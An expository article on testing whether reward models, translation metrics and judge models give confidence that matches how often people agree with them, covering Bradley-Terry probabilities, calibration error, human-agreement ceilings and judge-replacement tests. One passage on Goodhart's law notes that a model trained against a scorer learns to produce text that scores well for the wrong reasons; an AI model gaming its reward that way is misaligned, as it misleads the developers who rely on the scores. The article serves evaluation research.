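# Checking whether a reward model's or text-quality metric's confidence matches human agreement

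## What it means to check a scorer, and why correlation is not enough

A scorer is any model or formula that rates text written by a machine. Developers of chatbots, translation systems and summarisers rely on scorers because people cannot read and grade everything these systems produce. The obvious way to test a scorer is to compare its ratings with human ratings of the same texts. Most published tests of this kind check whether the scorer puts the better text first and whether its scores rise and fall with the human ones. These tests provide little information about what the size of a score means. Users tend to read a wide margin between two answers' scores as near certainty, and they may be wrong. Calibration is the match between the confidence a scorer gives and the rate at which people agree with it. If a scorer is calibrated, people agree with 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence.

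### Three kinds of scorer

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build one, which is to attach a small layer to a language model that turns its last internal state into a score, then train the result on pairs of responses from which a person has chosen the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses and learns from their scores to write more of the kind that score highly. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to one prompt and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

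People use text-quality metrics mainly to compare systems. Older metrics are formulas. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human-written one. Many newer metrics are neural networks. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) built one that scores a translation against its source sentence, without a human reference. They pretrained it on 657,000 translations that people had rated, then fine-tuned it on further ratings by minimizing the squared difference between its score and the human one. Its output is therefore a predicted rating, not a probability.

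A judge model is a general language model with instructions to grade. Its prompt contains the user's question, one or more answers and the criteria, and its output is text, typically an explanation followed by a grade or a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known example from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, in which the model's instructions are to ignore the order and length of two answers and to end with a letter for the better one or for a tie. Developers use judge models to compare systems and to produce the preference labels on which they train reward models. A letter alone doesn't show how confident the model is, so a tester has to measure confidence another way.

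Reward models, judge models and text-quality metrics overlap. Lambert treats judge models as a kind of reward model and calls the approach "generative reward modeling". Researchers were also using translation and summarisation metrics as training signals years before anyone applied RLHF to language models.

### Reading a score gap as a probability

Reward models come with a ready-made way of turning scores into probabilities, which CometKiwi's quality score and a judge model's letter lack. It goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength s, a positive number, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

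P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Reward models use an equivalent form in which each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, and the score can be any number. The formula then becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the score gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 62%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 5 gives 99.3%.

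Training looks for the scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice the developer minimises a loss for each pair,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the response that the person chose scores well above the other and large when it scores well below. Suppose many people had judged the same pair. The average loss would then be lowest when σ of the gap equalled the share of people who chose A, so the training objective does, in principle, aim at calibration.

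Reward models are usually trained on sparse preference data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such data with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 times per model on average. In a typical reward-model training set, each response is compared with one other response, once. With a single label per pair, a large network can keep lowering its training loss by widening the score gaps on pairs it already orders correctly, even without evidence that more people would agree. We therefore need to measure whether the probabilities hold on new pairs.

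Sun and colleagues spell out assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry probability, σ of the gap, is the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the population prefers A. Every response has a fixed underlying value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. If the differences follow a standard normal distribution instead, the result is an older model due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a gap of 0.5 means 69% rather than 62%. The logistic assumption also gives annotators' biases the same spread on every prompt. The spread is unlikely to be the same for a request for a poem as for a request for a sum, and where it differs, the same gap will correspond to different rates of agreement.

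### What the usual tests measure

Meta-evaluation means testing a scorer, usually against human judgements. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces its popularity in language research to a yearly competition in which machine-translation researchers have tested metrics since 2007. Researchers test metrics on single texts (the segment level) and on the average output of whole systems (the system level). A metric can do well at one level and badly at the other.

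Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the scorer puts the human-preferred text or system first. For N pairs of responses it is

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / N

and a coin toss would get 50%. Some benchmarks make the task harder by adding rivals. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the reward model four responses of which one is right, so that guessing earns 25%.

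Rank correlation suits cases where the human labels are ratings. The tester ranks the texts by human rating, ranks them again by score, and computes how closely the two rankings agree. Spearman's coefficient, the most common version, is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Rei and colleagues reported 0.572 for CometKiwi against human ratings of single sentences, the best multilingual result in that year's competition. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation compares the ratings and scores themselves and is 1 when they lie on a straight rising line.

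*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of calibration for rankings. For two texts, a model is calibrated if, for every α from 0 to 1, A wins in a share α of the pairs where the model gives A a probability α of winning. The definition applies to groups of pairs, because a single label can't refute a confidence of 62%, whether it agrees or disagrees with the model.

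An example shows how the older measures can fail to detect whether a scorer's confidence matches human agreement. Two scorers rate the same 100 pairs of texts. The small-gap scorer's ratings differ by 0.5 in every pair. The large-gap scorer's ratings are the same ratings multiplied by ten, so they differ by 5. Both scorers therefore prefer the same text in each pair, and people agree with that preference on 62 pairs and disagree on 38.

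Both scorers have a ranking accuracy of 62%. They also have the same Spearman and Pearson correlations, because multiplying scores by ten changes neither their order nor how closely they follow a straight line. A leaderboard of accuracies or correlations would therefore show a tie. But the small-gap scorer's confidence is 62%, which matches its accuracy exactly, while the large-gap scorer's is over 99%. Someone who relied on the higher figure would expect about one wrong verdict in 150 and would get 38 in 100. The Bradley-Terry loss differs between the two, averaging 0.66 for the small-gap scorer and 1.91 for the large-gap scorer. The expected calibration error and the Brier score, which calibration studies commonly use, also differ.

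But calibration alone doesn't make a scorer useful. The small-gap scorer gives 62% confidence to every pair, easy or hard, so its confidence doesn't help distinguish safe verdicts from doubtful ones. A useful scorer orders texts well, varies its confidence from pair to pair, and has confidence levels that match how often people agree with its verdicts.

Sun and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to find the better one. Any increasing transformation of the true values would therefore work as well as the values themselves. This is correct for best-of-N sampling, where the small-gap and large-gap scorers would pick the same response every time. But the size of the gap matters when someone uses it to decide which verdicts a person should review, or whether one translation system's half-point lead over another is worth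 acting on. It also matters in some training methods, where the gap is part of the learning signal.

Real reward models can rank differently on accuracy and calibration. Thies and colleagues took the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, converted their scores for each set of four responses into probabilities, and compared those with how often each response was the right one. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the two rankings did not fully match. The link was strongest for the categories on safety and on staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for precise instructions such as avoiding a given letter. They tentatively suggest that this is because one small slip makes a calculation wrong, while an answer can drift off topic by degrees, which confidence can track more easily. Malik and colleagues obtained the benchmark's labels mainly from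 checks of correctness. Two language models had to agree on factual accuracy, programs tested the precise instructions, and a majority vote with manual verification settled the mathematics. Results for agreement with a panel of human raters could therefore be different.

Thies and colleagues also prove that good calibration on pairs does not guarantee good calibration on longer lists. Suppose people are equally likely to put three texts in any of the six possible orders. A scorer gives a probability of one third to one order, one third to its exact reverse, and one twelfth to each of the other four. Its probabilities for every pair are then correctly 50–50, but its probabilities for the full orders are either double or half the correct one sixth. A tester who plans to use a reward model to choose among four or sixteen responses should therefore check its confidence in that choice directly.

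*InfAlign* (2024) uses "miscalibrated" in another sense, to describe a reward model whose scores for a language model's responses to a prompt do not match the ranks of those responses. Its test used 100 responses to each of ten prompts and did not compare the scores with human judgments of the responses.

### One job, two literatures

Gehrmann argues that people who build reward models have mostly not learned about calibration from people who build metrics, who have been testing scorers for longer. Reward models and metrics both judge the quality of generated text, and both aim to match human preferences. They also share faults, such as rewarding length or style over substance. But their developers publish separately, use different words for the same methods and repeat one another's mistakes. Gehrmann dates the split to the rise of RLHF. Before then, a new metric such as BLEURT would go through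 the translation community's yearly test and then serve as a reward. By Gehrmann's account, an influential 2020 paper on RLHF for summarisation compared its human preference data with ROUGE, an older formula that counts shared words, but did not use the newer metrics that compare meaning.

To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year from each field for 2021 to 2025, together with the works they cite, about 10,000 citations per field per year. He counted a citation as belonging to a field if the cited title or abstract contained one of that field's signal words, which were "metric" for metrics, "judge" for judge models, and "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward models. Citations from one field to another made up under 10% of the total. Reward-model papers cited their own field almost 40% of the time, and metrics papers cited theirs 15–20% of the time. The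 method is crude, because it would miss a metric described as an evaluation framework, and "policy" has meanings unrelated to reinforcement learning. Gehrmann found only 8, 25 and 43 judge-model papers in the last three years of the period, too few to conclude much. The pattern for the two larger fields held from year to year and in smaller samples. It is also consistent with where the cited work appeared, since reward-model papers cite machine-learning conferences far more than language-research ones.

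Gehrmann also ran CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter metric, on the hard translation pairs of *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual reward-model benchmark. It picked the human-preferred translation in 86% of English-to-Chinese pairs, against 80% for GPT-4o. It came within a point of the best large model from English to German, but fell well behind on translations into English. The English-to-Chinese win is narrow, since *M-RewardBench* used only 100 pairs per direction and reports two models that reached 85% on that set. The test may also have favoured CometKiwi, because its sentences come from the 2020 and 2021 translation competitions, according to *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), and Rei and colleagues trained some versions of the metric on human annotations from those years. The result does show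 that the benchmark had tested translation judgement without a translation metric as a baseline.

Gehrmann makes two claims about calibration. One is that metrics are "often not well-calibrated", citing *Navigating the Metrics Maze* by Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024). They asked how many points must separate two translation systems on a given metric before people notice a difference. Their study is about whole systems and what a difference in metric points means to people, so it supports the claim only in the broad sense that raw scores have no fixed meaning for users to read off.

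The other claim, that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 report accuracy and ignore calibration, is nearly right. One of the six categories in RewardBench 2, called Ties, contains questions with several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the Ties score depends on whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Malik and colleagues present this as a test of confidence, and it does measure more than the order of the answers. But it compares two gaps from the same model, and multiplying all the model's scores by ten widens both in proportion, so the small-gap and large-gap scorers would get the same mark.

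Gehrmann adds that choosing the best response comes closer to a system-level test. That seems doubtful, because the model still judges individual answers to a single prompt. The complaint about calibration does not depend on that claim.

Practice has changed a little since then. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both accuracy and calibration error on the original RewardBench, with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. Calibration error fell from 26.7% for an off-the-shelf model to 5.2% for the best version of the new method, while accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9%. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error under 3% on RM-Bench, after fitting a sigmoid to half of the benchmark and measuring on the other half. Malik and colleagues class RM-Bench as a test of correctness. In both papers, the developers tested their own models. Benchmarks have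 been slower to change. *RMGAP* (May 2026) scores reward models on pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and the consistency of their rankings when the prompt is reworded, but not on calibration.

Gehrmann still does not want the two fields to merge, mainly because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A language model trained against a scorer will learn to produce texts that score well for the wrong reasons, and a team that judged the outcome with the same scorer would not notice. An evaluation metric kept separate from the reward model provides an outside check. A merged field might also settle on a handful of benchmarks that everyone optimises for.

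Metrics and reward models also differ in purpose. A metric should measure a clearly defined quality in the same way everywhere, so that organisations can compare results. A reward model often encodes one organisation's rules about which requests to refuse and what counts as offensive, and Gehrmann doubts that a general benchmark is very informative about such a model. Gehrmann advises sharing methods, including calibration checks, but keeping the two kinds of scorer separate. Local rules matter from the first step of a calibration check, because a scorer built around one organisation's policy may be well calibrated for raters who follow that policy and poorly calibrated for everyone else.

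A full check starts by establishing whose judgements the scorer should match and how well those people agree with one another. The tester then converts each raw score or bare verdict into a confidence that can be compared with outcomes, measures how far that confidence is from the actual rate of agreement, and estimates how much of the gap is due to chance. The check also covers how large a score difference must be before people agree with it, what a good result still proves if the scorer was trained on the same human labels, and whether its ranking accuracy holds on unfamiliar text. The next step is to test whether a correction can repair the confidence, including on cases that weren't used to fit it. The last is to find out whether better calibration leads to better decisions, or to better models at the end of training.

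## Choosing the human judgements a scorer should match

A confidence of 80% is the probability of an event, so calibration is undefined until the tester chooses that event. It could be that a randomly chosen person agrees with the scorer's verdict, that the majority of a panel agrees, or that an expert agrees. A tester can also be stricter and require the panel to split 80 to 20. A scorer can be well calibrated for one of these targets and badly calibrated for another.

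### Four possible targets

Suppose a scorer compares 100 pairs of answers. On every pair, 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and the scorer picks A with 60% confidence. If the tester asks one randomly chosen person about each pair, that person's choice will match the scorer's on about 60 pairs, so the scorer is calibrated. If the tester asks a large panel and keeps only the majority label, the label is A every time. The scorer is then right on all 100 pairs and looks underconfident by 40 points. If a developer corrected for this by raising its confidence to 100%, the scorer would be overconfident by 40 points when predicting which answer the next reader will prefer.

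Majority labels also depend on the size of the panel. Three raters drawn from this population would produce a majority for A on only 65% of pairs, five raters on 68%, and about 100 raters on 98%. A calibration figure measured against majority labels is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports how many people voted.

A single random rater is the target that needs the fewest labels, one per pair. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) treats such a label as a draw from the pool's distribution of opinion, so over many pairs the agreement rate approaches the average share of raters who agree with the scorer. This target suits a scorer that has to predict how the next individual user will react. But single labels test only averages. Suppose half the pairs divide people 90 to 10, the other half divide them 50 to 50, and a scorer gives 70% confidence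 to all of them. The agreement rate is 70%, which matches the scorer's confidence, even though each confidence is off by 20 points.

Comparing the scorer with the full split of a panel's votes exposes that error. This target is useful when people need to know that an answer is contested, for instance to send it to a reviewer, but it requires many labels per item. For a pair on which people split 60–40, the observed share has a standard error of 24 percentage points with four raters, 11 with twenty and 5 with a hundred.

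Majority labels need at least three raters per item and suit a team that has to settle on one verdict. They can also replace expert verdicts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) approximates expert labels with the collective answers of several raters, because it assumes that researchers usually can't get expert-grade labels when experts are expensive and hard to find. An expert verdict is the right target for questions that lay readers can't judge, such as whether medical advice is sound or whether an answer follows an organisation's own policy. With one expert per item, the tester can't tell whether a second expert would agree.

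A tester who wants the full split of human judgements but can't collect many labels for every item has to choose which items get more. Lail compared ways of choosing on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged, for each item, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how people would divide on 3,113 items, and Lail combined each prediction with up to ten of the human labels. Adding labels to the tenth of items where the combined estimate was least secure reduced error by 15.0 units. Adding them where the estimate was closest to an even split reduced it by only 8.2, since an even split may reflect real disagreement, which more labels can't reduce. A much simpler rule, adding labels to the items that had the fewest, reduced error by 14.3.

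### Calibration when people disagree

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) makes the general case against majority labels. An oracle that knew exactly how people divide on every item, and gave those shares as its probabilities, would describe human opinion perfectly. Its top choice would always match the majority, so its accuracy would be 100%, but its confidence would be below 100% wherever people disagree. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy over groups of cases with similar confidence, would therefore be above zero. To reach an ECE of zero, the oracle would have to give 100% confidence even on items that divide people.

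Baan and colleagues showed this on part of ChaosNLI. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model fine-tuned for the task, had 0.14 and so looked better than a perfect model. The oracle's ECE is the average share of people outside the majority. It is high because ChaosNLI was limited to items on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed. The effect would be smaller in a dataset with less disagreement.

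They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the votes item by item. Their main measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. With only two options, this equals the absolute difference between the model's confidence in an option and that option's share of the votes. In the 60–40 example, it is 0 if the model gives the majority option 60% and 0.4 if it gives it 100%. A second measure compares how undecided the model and the people are, and a third checks whether both rank the options in the same order.

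Temperature scaling, a popular correction that softens all of a model's confidences by one constant, looked less effective when Baan and colleagues measured it against the human votes. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction reduced the number of very large errors, but it also left fewer items on which the model matched people almost exactly. This was the method's best case, because they chose the constant on the test items. They also built reference "models" from random samples of 20 of the 100 votes, which came far closer to the full panel than RoBERTa did, with or without the correction.

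The argument is arithmetic, so it applies to preferences between texts as much as to ChaosNLI's sentence pairs. It rules out only majority labels as the target on contested items, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A tester who keeps the individual votes can still compute ECE against a randomly drawn rater's label, and the oracle's expected error is then zero.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, bring the full split to reward models. They use a set of reward functions, each with a weight, and each function votes for the response to which it gives the higher score. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of functions that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The error is

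error = average over pairs of (share of functions for A − share of annotators for A)²

In the 60–40 example, if three of five equally weighted functions favour A, their combined error is zero. A single function that always picks the majority's choice has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

Halpern and colleagues prove that only on the order of 1/ε functions are needed to reach an error of ε, and that a developer can remove extreme functions and still match the votes almost as well. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build one step by step, training each new reward model on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the votes on unseen prompts better than any single voting function could. People labeled three of the datasets, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair. Models labeled the largest,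 PersonalLLM, so that result doesn't measure agreement among people.

The single-function baseline is weak because it has to give its whole vote to one side, whereas one reward model read through the Bradley-Terry formula can give a side 60% on its own. Thies and colleagues treat the calibration of a single reward model as a separate line of work, closer to their own. Unlike a single model, a set lets a developer train a different chatbot on each function, so that the answers users see still reflect minority preferences. The functions don't correspond to actual groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of opinion would produce the same splits.

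Small panels make every scorer's error look larger than it is. If p is the true share of people who prefer A and each pair has n raters, even a scorer that predicts p exactly has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For a 60–40 pair with four raters, that is 0.06, more than a third of the error of always siding with the majority. The added error is the same for every scorer tested on the same labels, so it doesn't bias comparisons between them.

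### When there is a right answer

Some tasks have a right answer, so when raters disagree, some of them are wrong. If 40% of raters prefer a proof with a hidden gap, a scorer that matches the 60–40 split is reproducing the rate at which people miss the gap. A scorer that reliably detects the gap should have a confidence near 100%, and the tester should compare that confidence with an expert's verdict or a mechanical check. A majority label is also acceptable if the panel is large and competent enough for its errors to cancel out.

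Most judgements of text quality mix matters of fact with matters of taste, and votes alone don't separate the two. One ChaosNLI item describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and adds that the woman is sewing. Of 100 people, 35 thought the second statement followed from the first, 34 thought it contradicted the first and 31 chose neither. Someone who weaves might say that a loom is not for sewing, so the 66 people who didn't choose contradiction were wrong. Baan and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell real disagreement from carelessness, and rely on ChaosNLI's strict quality control to limit carelessness. A practical test is to have several experts label a sample of the disputed items. If the experts agree, the lay split was mostly error, but if they also disagree, the scorer should match the split.

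Even then, matching the split may be the wrong goal for a product. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, giving a neutral answer or refusing is often safer than giving a range of answers in proportion to public opinion.

### Estimating the human ceiling

The human ceiling is how often one person agrees with other people on the same items. It helps in judging a scorer's agreement with people, since 70% is poor if people agree with one another 95% of the time but good if they agree 65% of the time. A scorer can exceed this ceiling by always picking the majority answer, because individuals sometimes prefer the minority one. In the 60–40 example, two random people agree on 52% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a scorer that always picks A agrees with a random person on 60%.

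If the target is a random rater's choice, a scorer's average confidence should not exceed the average majority share, because no scorer can agree with raters more often than the majority side does. In the Reddit summarisation data that Halpern and colleagues used, the average majority share was 84%, from about 7.6 annotators per pair. A scorer that averaged 95% confidence on that data would be overconfident, whatever other tests showed. Small panels make this limit look higher than it is. Three raters choosing at random between two options would produce an average majority share of 75%, so the 74% in HelpSteer2, with 3.5 annotators per pair, is weak evidence of consensus.

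Testers often estimate the human ceiling unfairly by comparing the scorer with a pooled label, such as the median of all the ratings, but comparing the human raters with one another. Pooling averages out individual errors, so the scorer gets an easier target. To make the comparison fair, the tester holds out one rater, pools the others' ratings, and compares both the scorer and the held-out rater with that pooled label. The tester repeats this for each rater and averages the results. In the 60–40 example with a large panel, the held-out rater matches the majority of the others on 60% of pairs, which is the figure to compare with the scorer's 100%.

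He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, used a held-out rater to re-examine three software-engineering benchmarks. The first has 1,163 short summaries of code, with three ratings each. The second has 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing a change, and six volunteers rated each message for what it says about the change and the reason for it. The third has 124 pieces of Java code that nine students rated for readability. For each benchmark, they used the judge model that the original study had found best, which was GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for the Java code. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

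| Task and criterion | Held-out human | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 |
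| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The judge fell below the human baseline in all nine comparisons, though the readability gap was not statistically significant. The unfair baseline would have reversed two of these results, because agreement between the human raters was only 0.69 on why a change was made and 0.23 on readability, below the judges' 0.75 and 0.28.

He and colleagues also grouped the items by how far the human raters agreed, because earlier researchers had noticed that judge models seem to outperform people on the most disputed items. On summaries whose content all three raters disagreed about, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was above 0.4, while human agreement was around zero. To explain this lead, they held out one human rater to act as the judge and counted a summary as disputed if the other two disagreed. The held-out human had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and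 0.39 for Python. Selecting items on which certain raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will look inconsistent, so anyone not used in the selection looks better by comparison. GPT-4-turbo's lead is therefore not evidence that it judges hard cases better than people do.

Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve the results, though He and colleagues ran them with prompts that the original studies had written for older models. Two methods that combine several model calls reached the human baseline on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46. The main comparison is slightly uneven because it compares the judge with the median of the whole panel, but the held-out human with the median of the other raters. When both were compared with the same remaining raters, GPT-4 still scored below the human on the commit messages with the most agreement,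 but Mistral Large's clearest shortfall on readability halved and was no longer significant. These results apply only to software engineering, since ceilings differ between domains.

### Testing whether a judge model can replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer on whether to use a judge, which a team can't get from a gap between two agreement figures.

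1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge model.
2. The tester sets one person aside and computes, for each item, how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining people. The tester does the same for the absent person's label. For categories, the measure is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label, and for ratings it is the typical distance from theirs.
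3. The tester counts the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. The tester subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. A paired t-test then shows whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced figure.
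5. The tester repeats this for every person and applies a statistical correction that limits false positives across the related tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance means that a judge can win while being somewhat worse than the person it is compared with. Against an expert the allowance is 20 points, so 75% for the judge and 85% for the expert can count as a win if there are enough items. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price. The result also depends on who the people are, since a weak panel is easier to beat, and Calderon and colleagues want researchers to publish the panel's own agreement alongside the result.

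The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With plain prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, but two passed on SummEval when the prompt included four worked examples. The MT-Bench result is based on little data, because each item had about two expert labels on average, so the "remaining panel" was often one person.

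In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) object that the method needs the same people to label every item, which 11 of the 20 datasets they collected don't provide. Their replacement ignores who gave which label. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the judge's label, and checks whether the three labels still agree as much. The judge passes if the data rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. Across 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

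Omar and colleagues could check the test itself because one of their datasets, a set of photographs with known contents, has right answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is unreliable where people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they advise using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs have lower agreement than that.

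Pooling raters can also hide which of them a judge matches. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters. They also offer a stricter variant of the test in which a judge fails if it makes the panel more uniform than people are, because such a judge would conceal real differences of opinion.

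Neither test uses the judge's confidence. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure for comparing judges, the best possible judge always gives the majority label, or the mean for ratings. In the 60–40 example, that judge would pick A on every pair and get the same result whether its confidence was 60% or 100%.

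## Turning scores into confidence that can be tested

To test a scorer's confidence, the tester needs a probability of the chosen target event for each verdict. Most scorers don't produce that probability directly, so the tester has to convert their output. A careless conversion can make a well-calibrated scorer look badly calibrated.

### Reward models

A Bradley-Terry reward model's confidence that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), the sigmoid of the score gap. Computing it requires running the model once per answer.

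A single reward score can't be converted into a probability on its own. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the differences between scores nor the training loss, so a score of 4 could equally be 104. Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts, and an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another. To get a probability for one answer, the tester has to pick a reference answer to the same prompt and use the two scores to compute the chance that people prefer the answer to the reference.

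Multiplying the scores does change every confidence, as with the small-gap and large-gap scorers. If a developer rescales the scores after training, the sigmoid no longer gives the probabilities the model learned.

When a reward model chooses among several answers, the softmax gives the chance that each one is the best:

P(i is best) = e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + … + e^r(N))

With two answers, this reduces to the sigmoid. With more, the confidence that an answer is the best can be much lower than its chance of beating any single rival. An answer that scores 2 points higher than each of 15 rivals has an 88% chance of beating any one of them, but only a 33% chance of being the best of the sixteen.

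The softmax gives the wrong probabilities when some answers are near-copies of each other. Suppose two different answers have equal scores, so each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the model adds a near-copy of the first, the softmax gives each of the three answers 33%. But the half of readers who preferred the second answer still prefer it, so the true split is closer to 50% for the second answer and 25% for each of the other two. Best-of-N sampling often produces such near-copies, because all the answers come from one model.

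Some developers train several reward models, for instance from different random starting points, and treat the spread of their scores as a sign of doubt. The tester can turn such an ensemble into a confidence by averaging the models' probabilities:

P(A over B) = average over models k of σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

If two models give gaps of 3 and −1, averaging their probabilities gives 61%, while taking the sigmoid of the average gap gives 73%. An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run the scorer, though less so if its members share one language model and differ only in their last layers.

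The spread measures how much the models differ because their data were limited, not how much people differ. On a pair that divides people 60–40, well-trained models would all give a gap of about 0.4, so there would be no spread. Models trained on the same data can also share a mistake, which the spread wouldn't reveal.

The arbitrary constant can also inflate the measured disagreement between models. If one model scores two answers 3 and 2 and another scores them 13 and 12, the gap is 1 for both models, but the standard deviation of each answer's score is about 7. The tester should therefore compute the spread of the gaps. Developers can also keep the scores centred near zero during training, as *RewardUQ* (2026) recommends.

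### Metrics that predict ratings

For CometKiwi and other metrics that predict ratings, the sigmoid of the score gap isn't the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring text. If a metric scores two translations 0.85 and 0.80, the sigmoid of the gap is 51%, but people might prefer the first translation almost every time.

A metric trained with squared error learns to predict a text's average rating, but not how widely individual ratings vary around it. Suppose the two predictions are correct and individual ratings follow independent normal distributions. A person will then rate the first translation higher 96% of the time if the ratings' standard deviation is 0.02, but only 57% of the time if it is 0.2.

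The tester therefore has to fit a link from score gap to agreement on pairs that people have judged. The simplest link has one constant, a:

P(A over B) = σ(a × (m(A) − m(B)))

where m is the metric's score. If people agree with 70% of verdicts that have a gap of 0.05, a is about 17, and a gap of 0.1 should then mean 84%. The formula has no added constant because swapping the two texts must turn 70% into 30%. The tester has to measure calibration on pairs that did not help to set a.

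A judge model that grades each answer separately also needs a link, and ties are a further problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different grades, and two thirds of comparisons between similar candidates ended in a tie. A tied pair gets 50% whatever the value of a. Yet GPT-5 could often tell such answers apart when it saw both together. On 3,662 pairs where the grades tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, it almost always picked a winner, and 78.5% of its picks matched the reference labels. Those labels were scores released with the data, not the votes of a human panel.

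### Judge models

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. If a judge has to write A or B, the tester can take the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to add up to one. The larger is the judge's confidence in its verdict. The same verdict can take several forms, such as "YES" and "Yes", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up all of them:

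P(yes) = (total probability of "yes" tokens) / (total probability of "yes" and "no" tokens)

This method needs no extra calls, but the provider has to return the probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that access has narrowed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them for five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature from its top models with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models have never had it. Even with access, the probability of a verdict outside the returned list is unknown.

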